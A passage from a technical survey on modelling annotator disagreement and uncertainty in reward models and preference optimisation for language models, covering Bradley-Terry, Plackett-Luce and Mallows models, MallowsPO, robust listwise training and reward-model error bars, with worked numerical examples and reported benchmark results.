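| Each of the other four orders | 0 | 0.17 |
| B comes first | 0 | 0.33 |
| Expected misordered pairs if one reports A, B, C | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The pairwise probabilities match, so a Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same reward in both cases. Plackett-Luce then assigns every order a probability of 0.17. That is right for the indifferent people but badly wrong for the camps, because it gives B a one-in-three chance of coming first when nobody would put B first. If the camps contain 60% and 40% of people, the fitted rewards still imply a 33% chance that B comes first. The expected number of misordered pairs depends only on the pairwise probabilities, so it can't distinguish the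 two populations either. A Mallows model with a single central order also fits both populations with λ = 0.

A few complete rankings would be enough to distinguish the populations, since the camps produce only two of the six orders. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a related result by Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue that pairwise labels alone may not be enough to distinguish groups with different preferences, and that ternary or richer feedback is needed. This is a good reason to have several people rank the same set of responses and to keep each person's ranking whole.

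When there are only two responses, each annotator's ranking is a single choice. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that an anonymous 50:50 vote fits three different situations. Each person may waver between the responses, the population may contain two groups with firm, opposing preferences, or people may have no preference but have to choose because the form requires it.

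Asking the same annotators twice shows whether a 50:50 vote comes from two firm camps. Two different people disagree half the time whether annotators belong to firm camps, waver, or have no preference and guess because the form requires an answer. When asked again, members of firm camps never contradict themselves, while people who waver do so half the time. Saravanan and colleagues show that the rate of disagreement between people minus the rate within one person measures exactly how much of the split is persistent. This difference is 0.5 for firm camps and zero for people who waver. It is also zero for people forced to guess, so identifying them requires an option to abstain.

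Applying the method to each pair separately takes a lot of data. The simulations by Saravanan and colleagues used 512 ordinary votes per pair, plus up to 64 repeated judgments and 64 votes with an option to abstain, while MultiPref has four votes per pair. A more realistic plan is to repeat a small share of the questions and estimate the persistent part for a whole category, such as pairs that differ mainly in length. Annotators must also have forgotten their earlier answers, or they will look more consistent than they are.

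### Rewards with a spread

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. They prove that when there is hidden context, ordinary Bradley-Terry training orders responses by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons a response wins against the alternatives.

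Ranking responses by Borda count can give a different order from ranking them by average benefit. In their example, a chatbot helps students with college admissions, and most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. If the information leaves 80% of users one unit worse off and the other 20% ten units better off, showing it gains 1.2 units per user on average. But 80% of users vote against it, so the reward model scores it lower. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds the same Borda ordering in direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Both papers show that anonymous votes cannot in general recover the average benefit.

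Distributional preference learning replaces the single reward with a distribution. In the simpler version, which Fang and colleagues later built on, each response has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced reward values, so the distribution can have two peaks, one for each camp. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* later built a similar model with ratings as the values. Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that the spread reflects hidden context and not epistemic uncertainty.

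Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on an Anthropic dataset in which raters had chosen the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The models did not see which instruction applied. The researchers then computed r², the share of all variation in reward that comes from differences between the responses' mean rewards. A lower r² indicates more hidden context. For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined.

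The spread was also useful for scoring. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, the two-peaked model preferred the harmful response 32.1% of the time when it compared mean scores. Comparing each response's first percentile instead, which penalises a wide spread, reduced the rate to 13.4%, and accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons stayed at 66.2%.

Ordinary disagreement between annotators proved much harder to detect than disagreement caused by two conflicting sets of instructions, which are an unusually large hidden difference. Zhang and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, which here is the chance that a signal ranks a random strongly split pair as more divisive than a random pair without such a split. Random guessing would score 0.5. On MultiPref, the mean-and-variance model scored 0.55, and it predicted annotators' choices with only 53% accuracy, compared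 with 66% for Bradley-Terry.

An even vote contains no information about the spread, because the formula gives 0.5 whenever the two means are equal, whatever the standard deviations are. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained on ties and strength of preference. In their model, each annotator draws a reward for each response, and the gap between the two rewards determines the label. A gap below 0.5 is a tie, a gap from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and a larger gap is a significant preference. Training brings the predicted shares of these labels close to the shares that annotators gave.

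Suppose again that the two means are equal. If the gap between draws has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts 90% ties, which is consistent with annotators being indifferent. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts only 13% ties and 62% significant preferences, half in each direction, which is consistent with annotators being divided into two opposing camps. To flag split pairs, the method subtracts a multiple of the two standard deviations from the difference between the means, and a low result suggests a split.

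This model matched Bradley-Terry's accuracy and raised the AUROC to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A model that predicted how many annotators would give each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. The gap between ordinary Bradley-Terry rewards scored 0.46 and 0.48 on the two datasets, slightly worse than chance, and a much larger public reward model scored 0.40 on MultiPref. At 0.62, the signal still puts the wrong pair first 38% of the time. That may be good enough for choosing which pairs to send to more annotators, but not for declaring a particular pair controversial.

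Fang and colleagues also found that a plain mean-and-variance model performed about as well as Bradley-Terry, and that its means and standard deviations were strongly correlated. Adding their two absolute quality labels per response weakened that correlation and, for models trained on MultiPref, raised accuracy on RewardBench from 73% to between 78% and 82%. But the extra labels came from strong reward models and judge models, so some of the gain may come from imitating those models' quality ratings.

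### A panel of reward functions

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, represent disagreement with several reward functions, each of which has its own consistent order. Every function has a weight, and the weights add up to one. For a pair of responses, p̂ is the total weight of the functions that prefer the first response, and p* is the share of annotators who prefer it. The set is ε-pairwise calibrated if

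average of (p̂ − p*)² ≤ ε

over prompts and pairs of responses. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, functions with about 70% of the weight should score A higher.

A small set of reward functions is enough in principle. If one could draw k annotators at random and copy each one's preferences into a reward function, the average squared error would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 functions, this bound is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of ten percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove that, for any ε, some set of size proportional to 1/ε has an average squared error of at most ε. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard even for a single prompt with every true vote share known, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist.

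They also prove that one can remove extreme reward functions with a limited loss of calibration. This guarantee is weak where people disagree a lot, because it defines "extreme" relative to the best single function. On MultiPref, the majority choice gets 63% of the votes on average, so even the best function disagrees with 37% of them. A function would have to disagree with more than 74% of votes to count as extreme, and the theorem would still allow such functions to hold more than half the weight.

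Halpern and colleagues add functions one at a time. They train each new reward model on the difference between the annotators' shares and the current set's shares, then readjust all the weights. They built sets of eight on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a summarisation dataset and PersonalLLM, whose ten "annotators" per pair are scores from models. Two to four functions were enough to achieve a lower calibration error than any single function could, and the gains tapered off at around six. The functions also ranked new responses differently from one another.

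The comparison with a single function is less demanding than it sounds, because it assumes that the function puts all its weight on one response. On a pair that annotators split 70:30, this gives a squared error of at least 0.09, whereas a Bradley-Terry model that predicted 0.7 would have no error. The set's advantage is that each member provides a complete order, from which developers can train a separate version of the language model.

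Those orders need not belong to any real group of people. In the example with three responses, a set with equal weight on A, B, C and C, B, A is perfectly calibrated, and nobody in it puts B first. A set with equal weight on B, A, C and C, A, B is also perfectly calibrated, but nobody in it puts A first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data cannot determine how many people would rank each response highest, which would take rankings or best-of-several choices. A calibrated set can therefore give trustworthy confidence for pairs while its probabilities for the top choice or a whole order remain arbitrary.

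### Noise or information

Developers who train on majority labels treat disagreement as noise around a right answer. People do make noisy judgments. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that one annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In a dataset of harmfulness ratings, 16.7% of annotators' ratings of differently worded but equivalent prompts were more than 30 points apart. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that the share of wrong labels in public preference datasets ranges from very small to nearly 50%, and warns that reward models memorise the errors. But this estimate assumes that each pair has a right answer, so it may count minority tastes as mistakes.

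*Beyond Binary Preferences* cites theoretical work showing that models can still learn from moderately noisy labels if the data are well structured. When Fang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on MultiPref, switching from vote shares to majority labels even raised accuracy on RewardBench, from 71.7% to 75.9%. On another benchmark, PPE-P, the switch lowered accuracy from 59.3% to 57.1% and made the predicted probabilities clearly worse.

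Averaging removes noise only if the annotators' errors cancel out, and in the harmfulness ratings they did not. The less consistent annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful than the others did, and removing their ratings changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Recruiting more annotators of the same kind would have made the original verdicts more precise without correcting the bias.

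The case for keeping disagreement rests on the causes that Zhang and colleagues found and on the effects of majority voting, which under-represented some sociodemographic groups in earlier research cited by *Hidden Consensus* (2026). In Kaufmann and colleagues' experiments, agreement among annotators was the most useful training signal, which also suggests that vote shares contain useful information. But none of this shows that a particular dissenting vote reflects a stable preference. Both positions are right about some pairs, and repeated judgments are the most direct way to find out how many.

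Annotators may disagree because some of them are wrong or because their preferences differ, and the same votes give different confidence numbers in the two cases. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B. If A is better and each annotator independently has a 60% chance of seeing this, the majority of 101 annotators will be right 98% of the time, and confidence in "A above B" should rise towards one as votes accumulate. If 60% of people like A more, the chance that the next reader agrees stays at 0.6. Anyone who reports a confidence number should therefore specify whether it refers to the majority's order or to the next reader's.

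Under the second view, it may also be necessary to report more than one order for a whole ranking. In the population with two firm camps, the order A, B, C has a probability of 0.5, well above the 0.17 for a random order, but this figure alone doesn't show that the other half of readers want the exact reverse. Reporting both orders, each with a share of 0.5, would show the split.

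## One number for the spread of a whole ranking

The dispersion parameter of the Mallows model is the most direct candidate for a single measure of confidence in a whole ranking. *MallowsPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses it to train language models, writing it as φ, which equals exp(−λ) in the earlier notation. Each reversed pair multiplies an order's probability by φ, so a smaller φ means closer agreement.

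### From φ to the probability of an order

To get a probability from φ, one has to divide by Z, the sum of φ^d over all possible orders, where d is the number of reversed pairs. With four responses the sum has 24 terms, but there is a shortcut. Build an order by inserting the responses one at a time, starting with A. B can go after A, which reverses no pair, or before it, which reverses one, so this step contributes a factor of 1 + φ. C has three possible places, which reverse zero, one or two pairs, and D has four. Every order arises in exactly one way, and the reversed pairs add up from step to step, so

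Z = (1 + φ) × (1 + φ + φ²) × (1 + φ + φ² + φ³)

The central order reverses nothing, so its probability is 1/Z. At φ = 0.5, Z is 1.5 × 1.75 × 1.875 = 4.92, and the central order has probability 0.20. The same reasoning gives the other figures in this table:

| φ | Probability of the central order | Chance that its first response comes first | Expected reversed pairs, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
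| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 1.64 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 3.00 |

If the Mallows model is right, φ therefore determines every other measure of confidence in the ranking. φ is also easier to compare across lists of different lengths than the probability of the exact order. With ten responses and φ = 0.5, the central order has a probability of 0.003, but two adjacent responses in it keep their relative order with probability 1/(1 + φ), or 0.67, the same as in a list of four.

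### A separate φ for each prompt

Chen and colleagues give each prompt its own φ because people agree more about some questions, such as the sum of one and one, than about others, such as the best American city to live in. Their method modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the language model itself as a reward model. In DPO, the reward g of a response is β times the logarithm of a ratio, the probability that the model in training gives the response divided by the probability that the original model gives it. The constant β controls how close the model stays to the original during training. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss on the difference between the rewards of the two responses being compared.

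Finding the central order for every prompt would be computationally hard. Chen and colleagues avoid this by letting g stand for a response's position in that order, which leads to

loss = −log σ(w × (g(winner) − g(loser))), with w = −2 log φ

Ordinary DPO is the case w = 1. This formula comes from a Mallows model that measures distance by squared differences in position. A second version keeps the Kendall distance and replaces σ with a more complicated function. Both versions train on pairs, so the loss never uses a complete ranking.

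Low dispersion means a large w. Suppose w is 2 for a prompt on which people agree and 0.5 for one on which they don't. With a reward gap of 1.0, the higher-reward response is then predicted to win 88% of the time on the first prompt and 62% on the second. At the start of training, when all gaps are zero, the loss pulls the two rewards apart four times as hard on the first prompt. Chen and colleagues describe this as giving more weight to prompts with low dispersion. But once the gap passes about 1.2, the pull is stronger on the second prompt, because the loss on the first is already close to its minimum. So w also affects how large the gap is when training stops.

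The weight w plays the same role as 1/q in Khorasani and colleagues' formula, but Chen and colleagues calculate it from the language model's own predictions instead of training a separate network. The calculation uses entropy, which measures how evenly a probability distribution is spread. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token (a word or part of a word) and log k when all k tokens in its vocabulary are equally likely. The method runs the original model over both responses in a pair, averages the entropy of its next-token predictions, and computes

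w = −c × log(average entropy / log k)

The constant c makes the average w in the dataset equal to 1, as in DPO. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, log k is 10.8. If c is 0.40, two prompts with average entropies of 0.5 and 1.5 have weights of about 1.22 and 0.78. The logarithm turns a threefold difference in entropy into a fairly small difference in weight.

The estimates look sensible on a set of dialogues from Anthropic. Prompts with low estimated dispersion include a question about which city the Summer Palace is in and a request to capitalise every word of the previous answer. Prompts with high estimated dispersion include "what are some cool ocean activities?" and a request for advice on becoming a world-famous writer. On IMDB film reviews, where the task is to continue a review in a positive tone, almost all weights fall between 0.8 and 1.2.

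### Entropy is not disagreement

There are many ways to write good advice on becoming a writer, so a model's predictions will have high entropy even if readers agree on which of two answers is better. Conversely, a model's predictions have low entropy when it refuses a borderline request with a stock phrase, yet Zhang and colleagues found that refusals are a common cause of disagreement among annotators. The estimate measures how many continuations are plausible under the model, which is at best indirect evidence about people's preferences.

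Chen and colleagues tested the estimate only on synthetic data. They drew rankings from a Mallows model with known φ, took the highest and lowest item in each as winner and loser, and computed the entropy of the winners and losers. This entropy closely tracked the true dispersion, but it came from the simulated preferences themselves, so the test supports the link between entropy and dispersion but not the use of token predictions in place of preferences. Also, because c fixes the average at 1 for every dataset, w can be used to compare how contested prompts seem, but it doesn't give a φ for calculating the probability of an order.

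The standard way to estimate φ is to collect many rankings of the same items. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) does this for five language models, using 15,000 rankings from a judge model. It tries all 120 possible central orders and then finds the φ that makes the rankings most probable. The central order stayed the same in all 1,000 refits on resampled data.

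Responses to a single prompt are rarely ranked that many times. Suppose the true φ is 0.5 and four people rank the same four responses. Even with the central order known, a typical estimate of φ would fall between about 0.3 and 0.7, and the corresponding probability of the central order would range from 0.38 down to 0.10. In practice the central order is uncertain too. *Joint Progression Modeling (JPM)* (2025), which combines partial rankings to model diseases that occur together, reports that Mallows fits to two to four partial rankings gave very different central orders from one run to the next. A Bradley-Terry fit was stable, so the paper used the Bradley-Terry order and set the dispersion by hand.

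### Does the number help in training?

A weight can improve training even if it measures disagreement poorly. Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, on the Anthropic dialogues and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of a DPO-trained copy. The table shows how often MallowsPO won, with ties counted as half a win:

| Test questions | β | Squared-distance version | Kendall version |
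|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues | 0.1 | 57.7% | 53.3% |
| Anthropic dialogues | 0.5 | 50.7% | 54.3% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.1 | 54.4% | 55.8% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.5 | 55.0% | 61.1% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 0.1 | 53.3% | 54.3% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 0.5 | 56.0% | 56.7% |

MallowsPO won more than half the time in all twelve comparisons, and most of its larger wins were on the two datasets it had not trained on. On the IMDB task, with the older model GPT-2 Large, the squared-distance version performed about as well as DPO, as expected when nearly all the weights are close to 1. The Kendall version reached the same accuracy while staying closer to the original model. It also beat DPO in a toy problem with five options, 16 comparisons and no prompts, where φ was fixed at 0.05. Dispersion could not vary between prompts there, so the advantage must come from the shape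 of the loss.

The gains were smaller with a stronger model. Chen and colleagues generated five answers to each prompt in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on the best and worst according to a reward model. They tested the result on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers, was 42.6% with DPO and 43.1% with MallowsPO. Adding the same weight to two DPO variants raised IPO's rate from 43.4% to 44.7% and SimPO's from 50.0% to 51.9%. The standard errors are about 0.8 points, so the gain over DPO in a single run could be chance, but MallowsPO also had a higher average than DPO over ten random seeds.

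Chen and colleagues leave open why MallowsPO beats DPO and how much the dispersion number contributes. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), an overlapping team, tested the weight in *RainbowPO* as one of several possible improvements to DPO. On its own, it changed four win rates by −0.9 to +2.3 points, an average gain of 0.2. Added after three other changes, it raised the length-controlled win rate from 48.5% to 51.7% with GPT-4 as the judge, but only from 63.4% to 63.9% with Llama 3 70B. The weight's effect seems to depend heavily on the rest of the training recipe.

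The main test since 2025 is *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025), which extends the entropy estimate from two responses to several and trains on the top two of five ranked responses. With Llama 3 8B, this method raised the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 40.2% to 53.0%, but the length-controlled rate only from 41.2% to 42.0%, which suggests that longer answers account for much of the gain. The length-controlled rate fell from 58.0% to 55.6% with Gemma 2 9B and rose from 23.3% to 29.6% with Mistral 7B. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts, the Llama model scored 37.2% against DPO's 32.6% when GPT-4.1 mini judged the answers, but both scored about 26% when GPT-5 mini was the judge.

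These results don't isolate the effect of φ either. Tang and Feng also replace the logarithmic loss with one that has an upper limit, which reduces the effect of a wrong label. Their further experiments vary the number of responses, the length of the ranking and β, but not φ. One could test the effect of φ by shuffling its estimates among the prompts, as Kaufmann and colleagues did with response times. If the shuffled estimates worked as well, the gain would not come from knowing which prompts people disagree about.

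### One number for several doubts

Even a perfectly measured φ cannot show which part of a ranking is in doubt. In the running example, B and C are nearly tied and D is clearly the worst. Suppose a very large number of raters rank them exactly as Plackett-Luce predicts. The best-fitting Mallows model has the same central order, A, B, C, D, and matches the raters' average of 1.26 reversed pairs, which requires φ = 0.385. The table compares it with the raters:

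| | Raters | Mallows |
|---|---|---|
| Order A, B, C, D | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Order A, C, B, D | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Order A, B, D, C | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| B beats C | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| C beats D | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| D comes last | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The model's confidence is roughly right for the ranking as a whole, but too high for the near-tie and much too low for the clear loser. More data would not fix this, because a Mallows model with the Kendall distance assigns the same probability to the order of every pair of neighbours.

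A single φ can also hide uncertainty about the top choice. For example, rewards of 2.2, 2.0, 1.0 and 0 have a near-tie for first place, while rewards of 2.2, 1.2, 0.2 and 0 have a near-tie for last. Both sets give a φ of about 0.44, which implies a 58% chance that the top response comes first. Under Plackett-Luce, that chance is 45% for the first set and 62% for the second.

Several generalisations relax this restriction. For four responses, Tang and Feng's distance is three for a swap of the first two, two for a swap of the middle two and one for a swap of the last two. The normalising product stays the same, so at φ = 0.5 the three swaps have probabilities of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.10. This assumes that raters seldom confuse the best responses, which would be wrong for any prompt where the top responses are nearly tied. *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics* (2025) instead raises each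 response's change of position to a power and learns that power from the data together with the dispersion. The power determines how heavily one large displacement counts relative to several small ones, but a swap at the top still counts the same as a swap at the bottom.

The generalised Mallows model, which Fligner and Verducci introduced in 1986, has a separate parameter for each position except the last. Fitted to the same raters, it has parameters of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.17, so it correctly places the least doubt at the end of the list. The order that swaps C and D now has a probability of 0.05, close to the true 0.04. The order that swaps B and C gets only 0.13 instead of 0.21, because each parameter applies to a position rather than to a particular pair of nearly tied responses. At the second position, raters choose B and C almost equally often and hardly ever choose D, but the model requires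 the probability to fall by the same factor from B to C as from C to D.

### Training against the worst order

A developer who cannot measure the doubt in a ranking can still prepare for it. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, treat each recorded ranking as possibly wrong and train against the worst alternative. They allow any probability distribution over orders that keeps at least 1 − ρ of its probability on the recorded order. Training then minimises the highest expected loss that any of these distributions can produce. That distribution puts all of the remaining ρ on the order with the highest loss, so

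robust loss = (1 − ρ) × loss(recorded order) + ρ × loss(worst order)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the Plackett-Luce probability, with DPO's implicit rewards as the scores. Wu and colleagues prove that the worst order always runs from the lowest score to the highest, so there is no need to check every possible order. Picking the lowest-scoring remaining response at each step keeps the denominators as large as possible, which makes the probability as small as possible.

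In the running example, the recorded order A, B, C, D has a loss of 1.36, and the worst order, D, C, B, A, has a loss of 6.57. With ρ = 0.05, the robust loss is 0.95 × 1.36 + 0.05 × 6.57 = 1.62. The second term grows as the scores spread out, so it discourages extreme confidence. With two responses and ρ = 0.05, the loss is lowest when the model gives the recorded winner a 95% chance.

The developer chooses one value of ρ for every ranking, so 1 − ρ does not measure confidence in a particular label. An obvious ranking and a near coin toss get the same allowance for error. The loss also guards against a complete reversal, which is unlikely, since an annotator who hesitated between B and C would hardly have reversed the whole list. This may be why only small values of ρ work. Wu and colleagues tried nine values on Qwen3 0.6B, a small language model, after swapping the two closest neighbours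 in 40% of the training rankings. They measured Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two orders agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. It was 0.268 at ρ = 0, rose slightly to 0.274 at 0.05, and fell to 0.226 at 0.3 and −0.053 at 1.

The main experiments used the four responses per prompt in UltraFeedback and corrupted the training rankings in two ways. One swapped the closest neighbours, and the other moved a lower-ranked response to first place. The test rankings stayed clean. The table gives Kendall's τ for ordinary Plackett-Luce training and for robust training with ρ = 0.05:

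| Training rankings | Qwen3 0.6B, ordinary | Qwen3 0.6B, robust | Qwen3 8B, ordinary | Qwen3 8B, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.288 | 0.276 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| 40% with a near-tie swapped | 0.268 | 0.274 | 0.348 | 0.356 |
| All with a near-tie swapped | 0.244 | 0.262 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| 40% with a false winner | 0.243 | 0.251 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| All with a false winner | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

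Robust training scores slightly lower than ordinary training on clean rankings and higher on all the corrupted ones, with the largest gain when every ranking has a false winner. Even in that case, τ is 0.15, so the model still misorders over 40% of pairs. Most of the other differences are too small to trust, since Qwen3 0.6B with ρ = 0.1 scored 0.284 on clean rankings in the main experiment but 0.261 in a separate sweep with the same setting. At ρ = 0.1, however, robust training did worse than ordinary training in seven of the eight corrupted cases.

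Wu and colleagues also trained models on their own responses, which a reward model ranked during training. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. For Qwen3 8B with four responses per prompt, the win rate was 23.8% at ρ = 0, 24.2% at 0.02, 28.9% at 0.05 and 25.8% at 0.1. With two responses per prompt, raising ρ from 0 to 0.05 increased the win rate from 25.0% to 27.7%, so a good part of the benefit doesn't depend on longer rankings. The smaller model did best at ρ = 0.02.

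Finding the best ρ for each model therefore takes trial and error. Wu and colleagues suggest that future methods could adapt ρ. If it varied from one ranking to the next, it would itself be a confidence signal, but setting it would first require an estimate of how uncertain each ranking is.

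## Error bars on reward model scores

A reward model scores some kinds of response more reliably than others, and error bars can show this. The model outputs a score r and an uncertainty u, which give an interval from r − βu to r + βu, where β is a multiplier the developer chooses. The uncertainty is epistemic, unlike the standard deviations that Fang and colleagues attach to rewards, which describe variation among readers. *RewardUQ* compares four ways of computing epistemic uncertainty under the same conditions.

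### Four ways to compute the uncertainty

The first method is an ensemble of small heads. A pretrained language model turns the prompt and response into an embedding z, a list of numbers that represents the text. The language model stays fixed, and the ETH Zurich researchers train 20 small neural networks, called heads, to turn z into a reward. Each head starts from different random weights, so the heads tend to agree where the training data settle the answer and may differ elsewhere. With K heads, the score is the average reward and the uncertainty is the standard deviation:

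r = (r₁ + … + r_K) / K

u = √( sum of (r_k − r)² / (K − 1) )

Two extra terms in the training loss affect these error bars. One keeps each head close to its own random starting point, so the heads stay different. The other pulls the two rewards in every training pair towards a sum of zero. Without it, one head might score everything five points higher than another, and u would be large even though both heads ranked every response identically.

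An ensemble of adapters uses the same two formulas. Adapters are small sets of trainable weights added to the layers of the language model. The ensemble has eight, each with its own simple head. Because adapters change the embedding, members can differ in how they represent a text as well as in how they score it. This takes more compute, since the model has to process the full text once with each adapter.

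Random dropout needs only one model. The researchers train a language model with DPO, which supplies an implicit reward, and randomly switch off between 1% and 10% of the numbers in its final embedding during training. Developers normally stop doing this once training ends, but the researchers continue while the model scores each response 20 times, with different numbers switched off each time. Again, r is the mean of these scores and u is their standard deviation.

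The Bayesian linear head multiplies the embedding by one vector of weights, θ, so the reward is θᵀz. It treats θ as uncertain, starting from a normal distribution around zero and updating it with the training pairs. The exact result is hard to compute, so the method fits a normal distribution around the best θ, a shortcut known as the Laplace approximation. The uncertainty is then

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), with H = sum of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

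The sum runs over the training pairs, z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of the starting assumption. H measures how much the training pairs differed in each direction of the embedding. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for completeness and one for formality. If the training pairs often differed in completeness but rarely in formality, H might have 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A response with z = (1, 0) has an uncertainty of √(1/100) = 0.1, and one with z = (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1.

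The full Laplace formula gives more weight to evenly matched pairs. The researchers left these weights out to avoid recomputing H whenever θ changed. Without them, u does not depend on the labels. Swapping the winner and loser of a training pair leaves its term in H unchanged, so u would be the same if annotators had labelled every pair at random. The error bar therefore measures how well the training pairs cover a kind of response but does not reflect conflicts among the labels.

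### Confident and right, confident and wrong

*RewardUQ* calls a pair confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. Suppose a reward model has judged 100 pairs:

| | Ranked correctly | Ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Confident (intervals apart) | 40 | 4 |
| Unconfident (intervals overlap) | 40 | 16 |

The confident-true rate is 0.40 and the confident-false rate is 0.04, both as shares of all pairs. The model is right on 91% of confident pairs and 71% of unconfident ones, so its error bars help identify which rankings are more likely to be right.

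To compare models, the researchers combine the two rates with the overall accuracy a:

ranking score = CT / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − CF / ((1 − a) + 0.2a)

where CT and CF are the confident-true and confident-false rates. The example scores 0.37. But if the same model reported no uncertainty at all, every pair would be confident, with CT = 0.80 and CF = 0.20, and the score would rise to 0.40. The ranking score can therefore favour a model with no error bars over one with informative ones. The researchers acknowledge that the score involves trade-offs. They also partly guard against this problem when choosing training settings, by first requiring an expected calibration error below 0.05 and a similar error for the interval bounds below 0.01.

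### What the comparison found

The researchers trained reward models on three preference datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), Skywork (about 77,000), and the Tulu 3 mixture (about 273,000). They started from two families of language models, Qwen3 and Skywork-Reward-V2. The Qwen3 models are general-purpose and have 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models are Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters that their developers had already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. The adapters and dropout took too much compute to test above 4 billion parameters. All results are for RewardBench.

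The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered most. The two methods that keep the language model fixed improved greatly when they started from a Skywork model, but did worse than adapters and dropout when they started from plain Qwen3. This makes sense because a head can use only the information already in the embedding. The researchers suggest that many earlier studies could have had better results, since most started from general-purpose models.

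The ranking score improved by less and less as models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. The confident-false rate fell with model size, but more slowly than the confident-true rate rose. Small models had a milder form of the problem, with most predictions close to 0.5 and slight overconfidence in the more certain ones. Across all settings, *RewardUQ* reports calibration errors below 0.10 for the predictions and below 0.04 for the bounds.

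Calibration is a weak requirement for the bounds, because very wide intervals meet it. The intervals also don't correspond to a fixed confidence level such as 95%. The multiplier β was 2 for the ensemble of heads and for dropout, but 0.5 for the Bayesian head.

### Wide intervals around a clear order

Overlapping intervals do not always mean that the order is in doubt. Suppose five ensemble members score responses A and B from the running example:

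| Member | A | B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.0 | −0.1 | 1.1 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.10 |

With β = 2, the interval for A runs from 0.4 to 3.6 and the interval for B from −0.7 to 2.7. Because they overlap heavily, *RewardUQ* would classify the pair as unconfident, with bounds of 0.10 and 0.99 on A's chance of winning. Yet all five members score A about one point above B. An interval for the difference in scores runs from 0.8 to 1.2, which puts A's chance of winning between 0.69 and 0.77.

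The members disagree mainly about the general level of the scores, which pairwise data cannot determine. Training can centre the scores, but a member may still be too generous to every answer to a particular prompt. Such an error affects A and B equally and cancels when one subtracts their scores. In general,

variance of the difference = u_A² + u_B² − 2 × covariance of the errors

The covariance is large when the two responses share most of their error. The overlap rule leaves it out and requires a gap greater than β(u_A + u_B), which is never less than β times the standard deviation of the difference. The rule is therefore too cautious in almost every case. Even when the errors are independent and equal in size, it requires a gap 41% larger than an interval for the difference would require. Some of the pairs that *RewardUQ* counts as unconfident may have a clear order.

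For the Bayesian head, the solution is to put the difference between the embeddings into the formula for u. In the two-number example, responses with z = (1, 1) and z = (0, 1) each have an uncertainty of about 1, because the training data contain little information about formality. But they are equally formal, so their difference is (1, 0) and its uncertainty is only 0.1.

Disagreement between reward models comes only partly from arbitrary score levels. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models gave widely varying scores to a simple answer about who created Superman. The differences between responses' scores also varied from model to model, so some of the uncertainty was about how to rank the responses.

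### Statistical intervals for a difference

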